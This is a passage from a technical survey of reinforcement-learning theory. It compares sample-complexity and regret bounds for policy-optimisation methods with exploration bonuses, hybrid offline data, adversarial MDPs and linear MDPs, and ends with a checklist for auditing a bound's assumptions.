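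PC-PG's bound averages over groups, but it still uses the maximum error within each group. If one sticky tile belonged to a hall zone where the best route spends a tenth of its time, the bound would rise to 400, even if the route never touched that tile. Because of the extra factor of 2/(1−γ), if all the bad zones are equally bad, PC-PG's bound is the smaller one only when the comparator spends less than (1−γ)/2 of its time in them, which is 5 per cent here.

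The average is enough because regression gives each group a single fitted value, the mean of its members' values weighted by how often each occurs in training. Bonuses raise the largest reward to order 1/(1−γ), so two members' values can differ by about ε_z/(1−γ)². The fitted value is therefore within about that distance of every member's value, whatever the weights, and the same error bound holds on the comparator's states as on the training states.

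Agarwal and colleagues also describe a problem whose features are useless in almost every state. At the start, action L gives a reward of 1/2 and leads to a state with no further reward, while R leads into a binary tree of depth H. The tree's features are arbitrary, except that they are orthogonal to the three features used outside it. The regression can therefore fit the state-action pairs outside the tree exactly without changing its fit inside, so the transfer error for the comparator that plays L is zero. PC-PG then finds a policy with value at least 1/2 − ε from a polynomial number of samples.

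A method that computes the value of R from its own estimates inside the tree would carry the errors in those estimates back to the start. PC-PG avoids this by using complete returns. Agarwal and colleagues do not prove that the other methods fail. PC-PG may still miss a better policy inside the tree.

### From ε^-11 to ε^-3

PC-PG's sample complexity is of order

W⁸ d³ log A/((1−γ)^15 ε^11) rollouts,

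where W bounds the length of the critic's weight vector. (One lemma in the proof seems to drop a factor of 1/(1−γ) when it converts bonuses into value. Restoring it would raise the power 15 to 18 and leave the power of ε unchanged.)

The exponent 11 comes from multiplying the number of rounds, the updates per round and the returns per update. The number of rounds is of order ε^-3 because β must be of order ε², since the critic can be wrong by about W√β just inside the known set and no bonus covers that error. The actor needs ε^-2 updates per round. Each update needs ε^-6 fresh returns because the regression's excess squared error must fall to order ε³, and stochastic gradient descent on M returns reduces it only as 1/√M. A faster regression would help only up to a point, since the covariance estimates alone take order ε^-9 samples.

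*Cautiously Optimistic Policy Optimization and Exploration with Linear Function Approximation* (Zanette, Cheng and Agarwal, 2021) presents COPOE, which keeps the cover and the complete returns but reduces all three counts. COPOE adds an elliptical bonus inside the known set, so the set's boundary no longer depends on ε. It trains a new policy only when the determinant of Λ has doubled, which happens about d log N times in N rounds. In the other rounds, it runs the latest policy and adds one feature vector to Λ.

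COPOE also reuses old returns through importance sampling, multiplying each return by the ratio of the current policy's probability of the actions taken to the old policy's. These ratios can grow very large over a long rollout, but the exponentiated-gradient steps are small enough to keep the ratio below 2 for about (1−γ)√T updates, so T updates need only √T/(1−γ) batches.

The last change is to the critic. COPOE subtracts the whole starting bonus before the regression, as PC-PG does, but adds back only half of it. In a linear MDP, the critic is then never above the optimistic value, at most one full bonus below it, and still above the true value. When the proof compares the policies, the comparator's estimation error is at most the bonus the comparator would have collected, so the two cancel. The bonuses along the learner's own path remain, as in the earlier optimistic proofs. Zanette and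 colleagues credit this change with saving a factor of 1/ε.

| Count | PC-PG | COPOE |
|---|---|---|
| Times the learner trains a new policy | ε^-3 | d, up to logarithms |
| Batches of returns for each new policy | ε^-2 | ε^-1 |
| Returns in each batch | ε^-6 | ε^-2 |
| Product | ε^-11 | ε^-3 |

COPOE's full rate is d³/((1−γ)^13 ε³) environment steps, and it depends on the transfer error in the same way as PC-PG. With γ = 0.9, d = 4, A = 4, ε = 1 and W = 1/(1−γ)², PC-PG's formula gives about 9 × 10^32 rollouts and COPOE's gives 6 × 10^14 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, and both are too large to be practical. Halving ε multiplies PC-PG's number by 2,048 and COPOE's by 8.

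The comparison table of Tan and colleagues omits the factor W⁸ from PC-PG's rate. Under this choice of W, that factor is H^16 if H stands for 1/(1−γ). The table also lists √K regret for COPOE, although Zanette and colleagues state only a sample complexity. The average gap in their proof shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds, but that number excludes the rollouts used to fit critics. Finding a policy and then playing it, as in the first section, gives regret of order K^(3/4) for COPOE and K^(11/12) for PC-PG.

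Value-based methods reach the ε^-2 rate in linear MDPs because they apply each new value function to all past transitions. Backups of this kind spread errors in the tree example. Zanette and colleagues leave open whether one method can have both the ε^-2 rate and the tolerance for modelling errors.

### Nonlinear critics

*Provably Correct Optimization and Exploration with Non-linear Policies* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2021) introduces ENIAC, which replaces the linear critic with a general function class F, such as neural networks. Feature covariance then no longer measures how well the data determine a value, so ENIAC uses a width instead. The width at a state-action pair is the largest difference there between the values of two functions in F that nearly agree on all the data from the policy cover. ENIAC treats pairs with a large width as unknown and gives them the bonus.

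For linear functions the width is proportional to the elliptical bonus √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), but for other classes it can behave very differently. Suppose F contains the functions max{0, x − c} for c between 0 and 1, and the learner has visited x = 0.5 a hundred times and observed a value of 0. Every c from 0.5 to 1 fits this data, so the possible values at x = 1 range from 0 to 0.5. The width there is therefore 0.5, and more visits to x = 0.5 would not reduce it. At x = 1, an elliptical bonus with the single feature x would be 0.20 times its multiplier, and it would keep shrinking with every visit to x = 0.5.

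The rest of the loop follows PC-PG. The critic is the function in F that best fits the returns minus the starting bonus, and the actor applies the exponentiated-gradient update in known states. This requires computing the width in every state the policy visits, which is slow for a robot acting in real time. Feng and colleagues therefore offer a version that updates the policy everywhere and mixes in a little uniform exploration. Its policy runs without the bonus, but the algorithm needs more samples by a factor polynomial in A.

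Feng and colleagues bound the number of interactions needed by a polynomial in the eluder dimension of F. The definition of this dimension resembles that of the Bellman eluder dimension from the section on reusing data, but uses differences between two functions instead of Bellman errors. The result extends PC-PG's kind of guarantee to nonlinear critics, whereas COPOE's ε^-3 guarantee is for linear ones.

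### When rewards change after exploration

PC-PG, COPOE and ENIAC all assume a fixed reward function. In the conversion to regret, the learner explores, picks a policy and plays it from then on. This conversion fails completely if an adversary sets the rewards.

An example with one state and two actions shows this. During an exploration phase of K_0 episodes, action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives 0, so the learner picks a. After that phase, the rewards swap. The learner's total reward is at most K_0, while always playing b gives K − K_0, so the regret is at least K − 2K_0. With a million episodes and 10,000 of exploration, the regret is at least 980,000. A longer phase doesn't help, because a learner that explores for a fixed share of the episodes can lose a fixed share of the reward.

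The linear regret comes from committing to a policy, which the learner need not do after an exploration phase. The transitions stay the same, so what it has learned about them remains valid. Under full information, it can spend K_0 episodes learning the transitions, which adds at most HK_0 to the regret, and then update its actor with every new reward function. The one-step inequality for the actor holds for any sequence of payoffs.

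With bandit feedback, the learner must also keep visiting states to observe their current rewards. The saved policies could take it there, but every episode spent on them counts towards the regret. Another problem is that PC-PG's critic regression would average returns from different reward functions as if they were repeated measurements of one quantity.

### Stored data in place of a bonus

In hybrid reinforcement learning, the learner has a dataset from earlier operation and can also collect new episodes. *Hybrid RL* (2022) introduced Hy-Q, a value-based method for this setting. The paper's theory shows that combining the two sources avoids the computational difficulties of learning from either alone. In online learning with general critics, the computational difficulty is searching for a bonus, as in Tan and colleagues' NORA.

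Zhou, Sekhari and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Data Enhanced On-Policy Policy Gradient with Provable Guarantees*, brought stored data to actor-critic methods. They combine it with on-policy training, which tolerates modelling errors better but can use more samples. Tan and colleagues report the sample complexity as

(log A + min{C_npg³, C_off⁶}) H^14 log|F|/ε^6,

where C_npg and C_off are coverage coefficients for the on-policy and the stored data. Because of the minimum, the better covered of the two sources sets the rate.

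Zhou, Sekhari and colleagues also claim √T regret after T updates. Tan and colleagues object that each update uses at least order T fresh on-policy samples, which the regret does not count. Since the average gap is of order 1/√T, reaching a gap of ε takes order ε^-2 updates, each with at least order ε^-2 samples, so the total is at least order ε^-4. Tan and colleagues' table lists the method's regret as linear when every sample counts. For fixed rewards, this is too pessimistic for a learner that may stop training, because finding an ε-optimal policy from ε^-6 samples and then playing it gives regret of order K^(6/7).

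Tan and colleagues give two non-optimistic algorithms that still achieve √K regret without the bonus. The first, NOAH-*, is NORA without the optimistic search, and it fits an ordinary critic to the stored and new data together. The second evaluates the current policy and refits the critic in every episode, but its bound is useful only when the policy class does not grow, as in the tabular setting.

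Without optimism, the critic's Bellman error ξ under the comparator no longer drops out of the regret decomposition. The stored data have to bound it. Let μ_h be the distribution of the stored samples at step h, and let c be the largest value of

(E_{π⋆}[ξ_h])²/E_{μ_h}[ξ_h²]

over all steps and all critics in the class, with Bellman errors for the optimal values. This is a single-policy concentrability coefficient, because the data only need to cover the comparator. Regression on N_off stored samples keeps E_{μ_h}[ξ_h²] below about H² log N_F/N_off, where N_F is the covering number from the section on reusing data. The comparator's error at each step is therefore at most H√(c log N_F/N_off). Adding up H steps and K episodes gives an extra regret of

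K H² √(c log N_F/N_off).

This term grows linearly in K if the dataset stays the same size. To keep it below ε per episode, the learner needs

N_off ≥ c H⁴ log N_F/ε²

stored samples, up to constants and logarithms. (The abstract has d in place of log N_F, which is right for linear critics.) A dataset of order K samples keeps the total regret at √K. The learner still needs about as many new episodes as the purely online method, so the stored data save the search for a bonus and do not shorten the training.

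If one stored sample in a hundred comes from the comparator, c is at most 100, wherever the rest come from. For linear critics with d = 4, H = 10, ε = 1 and four actions, the requirement is then 4 million stored samples and about 700,000 new episodes. With only 40,000 stored samples, the extra term is 10 per episode, which equals the maximum reward per episode. In the twenty-press lock, a log of random button presses includes the successful last press once in 2^20 episodes, so c is about a million, and stored data can replace the bonus only if the log comes from presses that opened the lock reasonably often.

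Keeping the optimism removes this risk. Tan and colleagues also run their optimistic method on the combined data and prove a bound that divides the state-action pairs at each step into two parts. In one part, the stored data must cover every policy's visits and limit the critic's errors. Exploration limits the errors in the other part. The algorithm doesn't need the division as input, and the bound holds for the best one. If the dataset is useless, all pairs fall in the exploration part and the bound reduces to the purely online rate.

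A good dataset reduces only the critic's share of the regret. In a tabular problem where the stored data thoroughly cover nine tenths of the state-action pairs, the exploration term falls by a factor of about three, while the actor's term, √(dH⁵K log A), stays the same. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* studies how many new samples a learner needs when it already has a particular dataset, in problems with linear structure. It gives an algorithm that is optimal up to factors of H, and an example where combining offline data with online learning provably beats using either alone.

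Tan and colleagues tested neural-network versions of their two non-optimistic algorithms against Cal-QL, an established hybrid method. The version based on NOAH-* did better than Cal-QL, and the one that evaluates the current policy did slightly worse. The NOAH-* version left out the actor resets that the theorem relies on. It also took the best of ten sampled actions to explore more, which Tan and colleagues say can be viewed as a form of optimism that takes little computation. The experiment therefore does not show that stored data alone were enough.

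## Adversarial losses seen only along the learner's path

In the toll example from the first section, a driver with bandit feedback sees only the tolls paid on the way. Earlier tolls may be unrelated to today's, so the critic cannot average over past episodes. It has to estimate the value of every action in every state from a single path through the network.

The literature on this problem uses losses instead of rewards. Let ℓ^k = 1 − r^k be the loss in episode k, and let V and Q be expected total losses. The update now multiplies each probability by exp(−η × estimated loss). The regret is unchanged, but an optimistic estimate is now an underestimate, so the learner subtracts bonuses instead of adding them. Each state also belongs to one step of the episode, and S counts the states at all H steps. In the earlier tabular bounds, S counted only the states at one step, so it was smaller by a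 factor of about H.

### Weighting a visit by its rarity

Let q^k(s) be the occupancy of state s under the learner's policy π^k, and let q^k(s, a) = q^k(s) π^k(a | s). The importance-weighted estimate of an action value is

Q̂^k(s, a) = L^k(s)/q^k(s, a) if the learner visits s in episode k and takes a there, and 0 otherwise,

where L^k(s) is the total loss from s to the end of the episode. Dividing by the probability of the visit makes the estimate correct on average. Suppose that q^k(s, a) is 1/200 and that the remaining loss is always 3. The estimate is then 600 in one episode out of 200 and 0 in the rest, which averages to 3. Its mean square is 1,800, whereas the square of the true value is 9. In general, the mean square can be as large as H²/q^k(s, a).

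The actor's one-step inequality assumed estimates between 0 and H, so it does not cover an estimate of 600. A different version charges for the average square instead of the largest value. For any estimates g^k with ηg^k ≥ −1,

Σ_k Σ_a (π^k(a | s) − π⋆(a | s)) g^k(s, a) ≤ (log A)/η + η Σ_k Σ_a π^k(a | s) g^k(s, a)².

The proof starts from the same identity as before, with −g^k in place of the critic's values, and bounds log Z using e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x², which holds for x ≥ −1.

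With the importance-weighted estimates, the last sum has an expected value of at most AH²/q^k(s) per episode, because each of the A actions contributes H²/q^k(s). The performance difference lemma then averages this over the comparator's states. Writing q⋆ for the comparator's occupancy, the cost per episode is

ηAH² Σ_s q⋆(s)/q^k(s).

In the twenty-press lock, the best policy is certain to be live at the last press, while the uniform policy is live there with probability 2^-19. With η = 0.0001, this one state adds about 42,000 to the bound in every episode, although the loss in an episode is at most 20. If the same terms were averaged over the states the learner visits, the factor q^k(s) would cancel, and each state would add ηAH² = 0.08, or at most 3.2 for all 40 states.

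### Moving the cost to the learner's states

We treat the bonus b^k(s) = ηAH²/q^k(s) as a second loss function. A policy π collects an expected total bonus of V^π(b^k) = Σ_s q^π(s) b^k(s), which is ηAH²S for the learner but can be much larger for the comparator.

Now suppose the learner runs its updates on the losses ℓ^k − b^k, and suppose for the moment that the variance cost does not change. Then

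Σ_k [V^{π^k}(ℓ^k − b^k) − V^{π⋆}(ℓ^k − b^k)] ≤ (H log A)/η + Σ_k V^{π⋆}(b^k).

Values are linear in the losses, so the left side equals Reg(K) − Σ_k V^{π^k}(b^k) + Σ_k V^{π⋆}(b^k). The comparator's bonuses appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

Reg(K) ≤ (H log A)/η + Σ_k V^{π^k}(b^k).

To run updates on ℓ^k − b^k, the learner subtracts from each estimated action value the bonus it expects to collect from that action onwards,

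B^k(s, a) = b^k(s) + E[Σ_{a′} π^k(a′ | s′) B^k(s′, a′)].

In the lock, this favours the correct button even at the first press, because only that button leads to the rarely visited live states later.

The bonus changes the variance term, contrary to what was assumed, because the actor's inequality now applies to Q̂^k − B^k, whose square is at most 2(Q̂^k)² + 2(B^k)². Doubling b^k covers the first part. If η is small enough that ηB^k ≤ 1/(2H), the second part contributes at most B^k/H, but this contribution again arises at the states the comparator visits. Enlarging b^k to cover it would also enlarge B^k, so the definition would be circular.

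### Why a factor of 1 + 1/H is enough

*Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs*, by Luo, Wei and Lee, breaks the circle by giving slightly more weight to later bonuses:

B^k(s, a) = b^k(s) + (1 + 1/H) E[Σ_{a′} π^k(a′ | s′) B^k(s′, a′)].

This is the dilated Bellman equation, and B^k is a dilated bonus. The extra weight on the next step compensates for the variance that the bonus creates there.

To prove this, fix an episode k and let B̄(s) = Σ_a π^k(a | s) B^k(s, a) be the learner's average bonus at s. Let X_h and β_h be the averages of B̄ and b^k over the comparator's states at step h. The comparator's actions at step h lead to its states at step h + 1, so by the dilated equation the average of B^k over the comparator's states and actions at step h is β_h + (1 + 1/H)X_{h+1}.

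The inequality for Q̂^k − B^k has two variance costs at step h: β_h for the loss estimates and X_h/H for the bonus. Converting it back into a statement about the true losses adds the learner's average bonus and subtracts the comparator's. The total at step h is

β_h + X_h/H + X_h − β_h − (1 + 1/H)X_{h+1} = (1 + 1/H)(X_h − X_{h+1}).

Summed over the steps, this telescopes to (1 + 1/H)X_1. Every episode starts at s_1, so X_1 is B̄(s_1), which depends only on the learner's policy. Expanding B̄(s_1) step by step gives each bonus a weight of at most (1 + 1/H)^(H−1) times the learner's occupancy. Since (1 + 1/H)^H is below 3,

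Reg(K) ≤ (H log A)/η + 3 Σ_k V^{π^k}(b^k).

With the ordinary Bellman equation, the same sum would leave (1/H) Σ_h X_h, an average over the comparator's states that nothing controls.

In the x/y problem, suppose the learner plays L one time in a hundred, the comparator always plays L, and the bonus is 0.01/q^k(s), which is 0.01 at the start, 1 at x and about 0.01 at y. With H = 2 the dilation factor is 1.5, so L gets a total bonus of 1.51, and the learner's average total bonus at the start is 0.04. The variance of the loss estimates contributes 1.01 along the comparator's path, and the variance of the bonus contributes (0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.52. Converting back to the true losses adds 0.04 and subtracts 1.51, for a total of 0.06, which is 1.5 × 0.04, as expected from the proof. Without dilation, the total would be 0.545, nearly all of it from the bonus's own variance at x.

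### When the learner does not know its occupancies

The estimate and the bonus both use q^k, which depends on the transition probabilities. Luo and colleagues keep a confidence set of transition functions that fit the data so far. From it they compute the largest and smallest plausible occupancies, q̄^k and q̲^k, by working backwards through the steps. The critic divides by q̄^k(s, a) + γ, where γ = 2ηH, so it tends to underestimate losses. The γ also keeps every estimate below H/γ = 1/(2η), as the actor's inequality requires. The bonus becomes

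b^k(s) = Σ_a π^k(a | s) · [3γH + H(q̄^k(s, a) − q̲^k(s, a))]/(q̄^k(s, a) + γ),

and the learner computes B^k with whichever plausible transitions make it largest.

Along the learner's path, the denominator roughly cancels, leaving a term of order ηH²SA per episode, plus H times the total width of the occupancy intervals. These widths add up to order HS√(AK) over K episodes, so the regret is of order H²S√(AK) with high probability. Shani, Efroni and colleagues previously proved a rate of K^(2/3) for policy optimisation in this setting in *Optimistic Policy Optimization with Bandit Feedback*.

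Occupancy-based methods already had the bound HS√(AK), which is smaller by a factor of H. They treat the whole occupancy as one decision. The expected loss is linear in the occupancy, but the learner must solve a convex optimisation problem over all plausible occupancies in every episode. Policy optimisation only multiplies and renormalises probabilities in each state.

### Regularised action values

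The extra factor of H arises because a proof that treats each state separately counts the variance of the same loss many times. A loss at the last press of the lock, for example, enters the estimated action values at all twenty presses, so the proof counts its variance twenty times.

Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs*, remove this repetition. They apply importance weights to single losses instead of totals, with ℓ̂^k(s, a) = ℓ^k(s, a)/(q̄^k(s, a) + γ) for visited pairs and 0 otherwise. Working backwards from the last step, they then compute

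Q̃(s, a) = ℓ̂^k(s, a) + E[Ṽ(s′)],
Ṽ(s) = −(1/η) log Σ_a π^k(a | s) exp(−ηQ̃(s, a)).

The actor runs the exponentiated-gradient update on these regularised action values. They differ from ordinary values only in that Ṽ is a soft minimum over the actions instead of an average. For example, if η = 0.001 and two equally likely actions have values 0 and 600, the average is 300 and the soft minimum is 256.

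The gap of 44 acts as an exploration bonus. Let g(s) be the gap between the average and the soft minimum at s. Then Ṽ is exactly the ordinary value function for the losses ℓ̂^k − g, so an ordinary critic with bonus g would produce the same update. For small η, the gap is about η/2 times the variance of Q̃ across the actions (45 in the example). The bonus therefore depends on the actual spread of the estimates, whereas b^k uses a worst-case bound on that spread.

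With known transitions, the proof splits the gap between the learner and the comparator, measured with the estimated losses, into two parts:

[V^{π^k}(s_1) − Ṽ(s_1)] + [Ṽ(s_1) − V^{π⋆}(s_1)].

The bracket on the right telescopes along the comparator's path to Σ_h E_{π⋆}[Ṽ(s_h) − Q̃(s_h, a_h)]. By the update rule, each difference inside the expectation equals 1/η times log(π^{k+1}(a_h | s_h)/π^k(a_h | s_h)). The sum over episodes is therefore at most (H log A)/η, with no variance term.

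The bracket on the left contains all the variance and concerns only the learner's own policy. Let Z be the total estimated loss in a random episode of π^k. The bracket is at most (η/2)E[Z²], and each loss enters Z only once. On average, E[Z²] is at most S(A + 2H). For A = 4 and H = 10, the factor multiplying ηSK is therefore 12, compared with AH² = 400 in the state-by-state argument. The regret for known transitions falls from order √(H³SAK) to order √(HS(H + A)K).

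With unknown transitions, the learner uses the plausible transitions that make Q̃ smallest. The widths of the occupancy intervals now multiply single losses, which are at most 1, instead of total losses of up to H. The regret is of order HS√(AK), which matches the occupancy-based methods, although the learner still updates the policy one state at a time.

The same algorithm works in linear mixture MDPs, with a confidence set built by regression. Its regret is then of order √(HSAK) + dS^(3/2)√(HK). The bound still depends on the number of states S, even though d parameters describe the transitions at each step, because the adversary may set the loss in each state independently.

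### Letting later episodes evaluate an earlier policy

The factor S in HS√(AK), compared with √S in the lower bound, comes from computing occupancies from past data. Earlier policies may rarely have visited the states that the current policy visits, so the occupancy intervals can be wide. *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) avoids these intervals by estimating 1/q^k(s, a) directly from episodes after k.

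If the learner kept playing π^k, it would return to the pair (s, a) after 1/q^k(s, a) episodes on average, so the waiting time would be an unbiased estimate. But freezing the policy slows learning. Kulkarni and colleagues keep updating the policy and correct for the change by rejection sampling. Suppose the learner visited (s, a) at step h of episode k, and let j be a later episode. The learner accepts episode j with probability

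½ Π_{i≤h} π^k(a_i | s_i)/π^j(a_i | s_i),

where the product runs over the first h states and actions of episode j. The ratio needs no transition probabilities, because they are the same under both policies and cancel. As long as the product never exceeds 2, episode j is accepted and visits (s, a) with probability exactly q^k(s, a)/2.

For example, suppose the earlier policy pressed the right button with probability 0.50 at each press of the three-press lock, and the later policy does so with probability 0.55. The later policy opens the lock in 16.6 per cent of episodes, and the learner accepts each of those episodes with probability 0.376. Accepted successes therefore make up 6.25 per cent of all episodes, half of the earlier policy's success rate of 12.5 per cent.

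The learner counts the number of episodes w until the first success and estimates the action value as L^k(s)·w/2. It cannot use past episodes for this count because π^k depends on them, so they are no longer fresh samples.

The estimate arrives late, so the learner treats it as delayed feedback. It adds L^k(s)/2 to the action's recorded loss after each attempt, instead of adding the whole estimate at the end. On average, each pair has about two unfinished estimates at a time, so the additions stay small and the policy changes slowly. The product of ratios then stays below 2 for about 1/(ηH³) episodes. The delay adds a term to the regret of the same form as the variance term, but larger by a factor of H.

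Pairs with occupancy below about ηH³ would take too long. The learner estimates their loss as 0, which is at most H too low, and the bonus covers the difference:

b^k(s) = Σ_a π^k(a | s) · (ηH³/q^k(s, a) if q^k(s, a) ≥ ηH³, and H otherwise).

Along the learner's path, each neglected pair adds at most H × ηH³ to the regret per episode, so all pairs together add at most order ηH⁴SA. Summing this over K episodes, adding the actor's H/η term and choosing the best η gives regret of order H^(5/2)√(SAK). With H = 10, A = 4, S = 2,000 and K = 1 trillion, the learner neglects pairs that it visits less than about once in three million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

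The algorithm still needs a confidence set to decide which pairs to neglect and to compute B^k, but this adds only a term to the regret that does not grow with K. The algorithm doesn't need dilation. The bonus is at most H in any state, so B^k is at most H² and its square adds order ηH⁵ per episode. Since S is at least H, this is no more than the ηH⁴SA already in the bound. The method also works when the losses of episode k actually arrive D_k episodes late, in which case the regret grows by order H³√(Σ_k D_k).

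### The tabular bounds compared

*Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) has since closed the gap to the lower bound with an algorithm whose regret is of order H√(SAK). It leaves open whether policy optimisation can achieve the same rate.

The table covers bandit feedback with unknown transitions. The last two columns give the coefficient of √K for H = 10 and A = 4, ignoring constants and logarithms.

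| Method | Leading term | S = 100 | S = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilated bonuses (Luo and colleagues) | H²S√(AK) | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| Regularised action values (Li and Tsuchiya), and earlier occupancy-based methods | HS√(AK) | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Introduced delays (Kulkarni and colleagues) | H^(5/2)√(SAK) | 6,325 | 28,284 |
| Lower bound, matched by *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound* | H√(SAK) | 200 | 894 |

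Introduced delays give a smaller leading term than regularised action values only if H^(5/2)√S < HS, which means S > H³. For H = 10, that is more than 1,000 states in total, or 100 per step. The twenty-press lock doesn't meet this condition, since H³ is 8,000 and S is only 40. Kulkarni and colleagues ask whether combining the two techniques would give H√(SAK).

The table omits terms that do not grow with K, and these can be very large. Li and Tsuchiya's theorem has a term of order S³A, which they say also appears in the best-known occupancy-based bound when its lower-order terms are written out. Kulkarni and colleagues' bound has a term of order H⁴S²A. Luo and colleagues list only H⁴, but their proof multiplies the same occupancy widths by H, so their bound should also contain a term of order HS³A.

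For S = 2,000, H = 10 and A = 4, the additive terms S³A and H⁴S²A are 32 billion and 160 billion. The second is the term for introduced delays, and it is smaller than the first only when S > H⁴. With both terms included, introduced delays give the smaller bound only after about 10^14 episodes, even though S is above H³.

The theorems also assume different adversaries. Luo et al. and Kulkarni et al. require the adversary to fix all losses before the first episode. Li and Tsuchiya allow losses that depend on earlier episodes, so only their theorem covers a toll operator who sets tolls based on the driver's past routes.

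With full information, the learner needs no importance weights, and only the unknown transitions make the problem hard. *Narrowing the Gap between Adversarial and Stochastic MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Tiapkin, Chzhen and Stoltz, 2024) reduced the factor S to √S in this setting before anyone had done so for bandit feedback. Li and Tsuchiya report its rate as H³√(SAK), and Kulkarni and colleagues report it as H^(7/2)√(SAK). Counting states per step in one case and over all steps in the other would explain the extra factor of √H. Other full-information methods achieve HS√(AK), and even the smaller of the two reported rates improves on this only when S > H⁴.

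### Linear MDPs, from K^(14/15) to √K

In a linear MDP, the counterpart of dividing by the occupancy is multiplying by an inverse matrix. Let Σ_h^k be the average of φφᵀ over the states and actions that π^k visits at step h. If the learner observes features φ_h^k at step h of episode k and a loss of L_h^k from there to the end, the estimate is

Q̂^k(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ (Σ_h^k)⁻¹ φ_h^k L_h^k.

With one feature per state-action pair, this is the importance-weighted estimate again. The learner does not know Σ_h^k, and its inverse is very large in directions that π^k rarely visits.

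Luo and colleagues gave the first algorithm with sublinear regret for this setting, at a rate of d²H⁴K^(14/15). It first builds a policy cover similar to PC-PG's. It then freezes each policy for a block of episodes to estimate the inverse, and in each episode it runs the cover with a small probability so that the bonuses stay bounded. The probability has to be small because these exploratory episodes count towards the regret. A simulator that can sample the next state from any state and action improves the rate to K^(2/3), but the number of simulator calls is then exponential in H.

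Kulkarni and colleagues recount that later work improved the regret bound to K^(8/9) (Dai and colleagues, 2023), then K^(6/7) (Sherman and colleagues, 2023), then K^(3/4) (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2024). Liu, Wei and Zimmert also reached √K with a bandit algorithm over exponentially many policies, which is far too slow in practice. With full information, the warm-up and feature-contraction methods described earlier had already achieved √K efficiently.

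| Result under bandit feedback | Regret in K | Polynomial time | Growth in K that halves the average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | K^(14/15) | Yes | 32,768 times |
| Dai and colleagues | K^(8/9) | Yes | 512 times |
| Sherman and colleagues | K^(6/7) | Yes | 128 times |
| Liu, Wei and Zimmert | K^(3/4) | Yes | 16 times |
| Liu, Wei and Zimmert, over all policies | √K | No | 4 times |
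| Two results from autumn 2026 | √K | Yes | 4 times |

One of the two 2026 results extends the introduced delays. In the tabular case, counting attempts works because 1/q = ½ Σ_{n≥1} (1 − q/2)^(n−1), where each term is half the probability that the first n − 1 attempts all fail. The inverse of a matrix has the same expansion, and each accepted later episode supplies one factor of the product in every term. With matrices, however, no single success ends the sum, so the learner has to cut it off, and it does so too early for rarely visited directions.

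Kulkarni and colleagues therefore use the last √K episodes to sort the features into about log K regions, so that no direction is rare within a region. They then estimate a separate inverse for each one. A small share of the features, of order d³/√K, falls outside every region, and these get a large bonus. The regret is of order d³H⁴√K with high probability.

The other result, from *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zhou, 2026), is occupancy-based. The paper represents each policy by its expected features at all H steps, a vector of dH numbers. A policy's expected loss is linear in this vector, so the problem becomes a linear bandit. The learner does not know which vectors correspond to real policies, so it keeps a convex set that contains all such vectors with high probability and runs exponential weights over that set.

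In each episode, the algorithm picks 2dH test points around the mean of the resulting distribution. For each point, it either finds a mixture of policies whose average features are close to that point, or proves that the point is infeasible and cuts it out of the set. Once every test point has a mixture, the algorithm draws one of the policies and plays it.

This method also needs a bonus. The mixtures match the test points only approximately, which biases the loss estimates, and the effect of the bias is largest when the distribution puts little weight near the comparator. The bonus replaces this dependence on the comparator with a term that depends only on how well the mixtures match the test points. The algorithm needs only the total loss of each episode. Its regret is of order d⁵H^(9/2)√K in expectation, not with high probability. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that it has to solve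 on the order of K² or more linear optimisation problems, while their own method updates the policy by a formula.

For d = 4 and H = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret falls to 1 per episode after about 4 × 10^11 episodes for the method that introduces delays and 10^15 for the occupancy-based method. Liu, Wei and Zimmert's bound, d^(3/2)H³K^(3/4), takes about 4 × 10^15 episodes to reach that level. The best known lower bound, dH^(3/2)√K, would allow an algorithm to reach it in 16,000 episodes.

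## Auditing the assumptions behind a bound

A regret theorem is useful for a particular problem if the problem meets the theorem's assumptions and the bound is small at the number of episodes available. Checking this involves inserting numbers into the bound, finding the line of the proof that uses each assumption, and confirming that the code runs the update and returns the policy that the theorem describes. Comparing the rate with a lower bound shows how much a better method could gain. The main example here is the theorem of Cai and colleagues for OPPO.

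### Putting numbers into the bound

With d = H = 10, OPPO's bound of dH²√K is 1,000√K, so the average loss is at most 1,000/√K per episode. No policy can lose more than 10 per episode, so the bound is vacuous until K exceeds 10,000. The bound on the average loss falls to 1, a tenth of the maximum, only after a million episodes. Even then, the learner could have lost the full 10 in 100,000 of those episodes.

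These figures leave out constants and logarithms. The full theorem multiplies the bound by log(dHK/δ) and by a constant that Cai and colleagues do not specify. With δ = 0.01 and the constant set to 1, the theorem guarantees an average loss of at most 1 only after about 890 million episodes. For a budget of 100,000 episodes, the simplified formula gives an average loss of 3.2, but the logarithm raises it to 65, which guarantees nothing. An actual run may do far better, but the theorem can't justify that budget.

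### Where each assumption enters the proof

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Known features | The inputs to the regression and the bonus | The learner can compute neither |
| Linear transitions | The expected next value equals x · θ_h, or φ · w in a linear MDP | The regression has a bias that more data does not remove and the bonus does not cover |
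| Realisability | Some critic in the class has the right values | Every episode can add a fixed loss, so regret can grow linearly |
| Closure under Bellman backups | The targets at step h contain the estimates for step h + 1 | The targets can fall outside the class even if the true values are in it |
| Rewards in [0, 1] | The cap H − h + 1, the one-step inequality and the noise bound in β | The cap can cut off true values, which destroys optimism |
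| Finitely many actions | KL(π⋆ ‖ π¹) ≤ log A | With continuous actions, the divergence can be infinite |
| Fixed start state | The sum over episodes moves inside the comparator's expectation | The divergences no longer telescope |
| Known K | The step size η and the logarithm in β | The step size is too large or too small |
| Random past policy as output | Dividing Reg(K) by K | The last policy has no guarantee |

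If rewards range up to 100, the learner can divide them by 100 to satisfy the reward assumption, but the bound on the loss in the original units is then 100 times as large.

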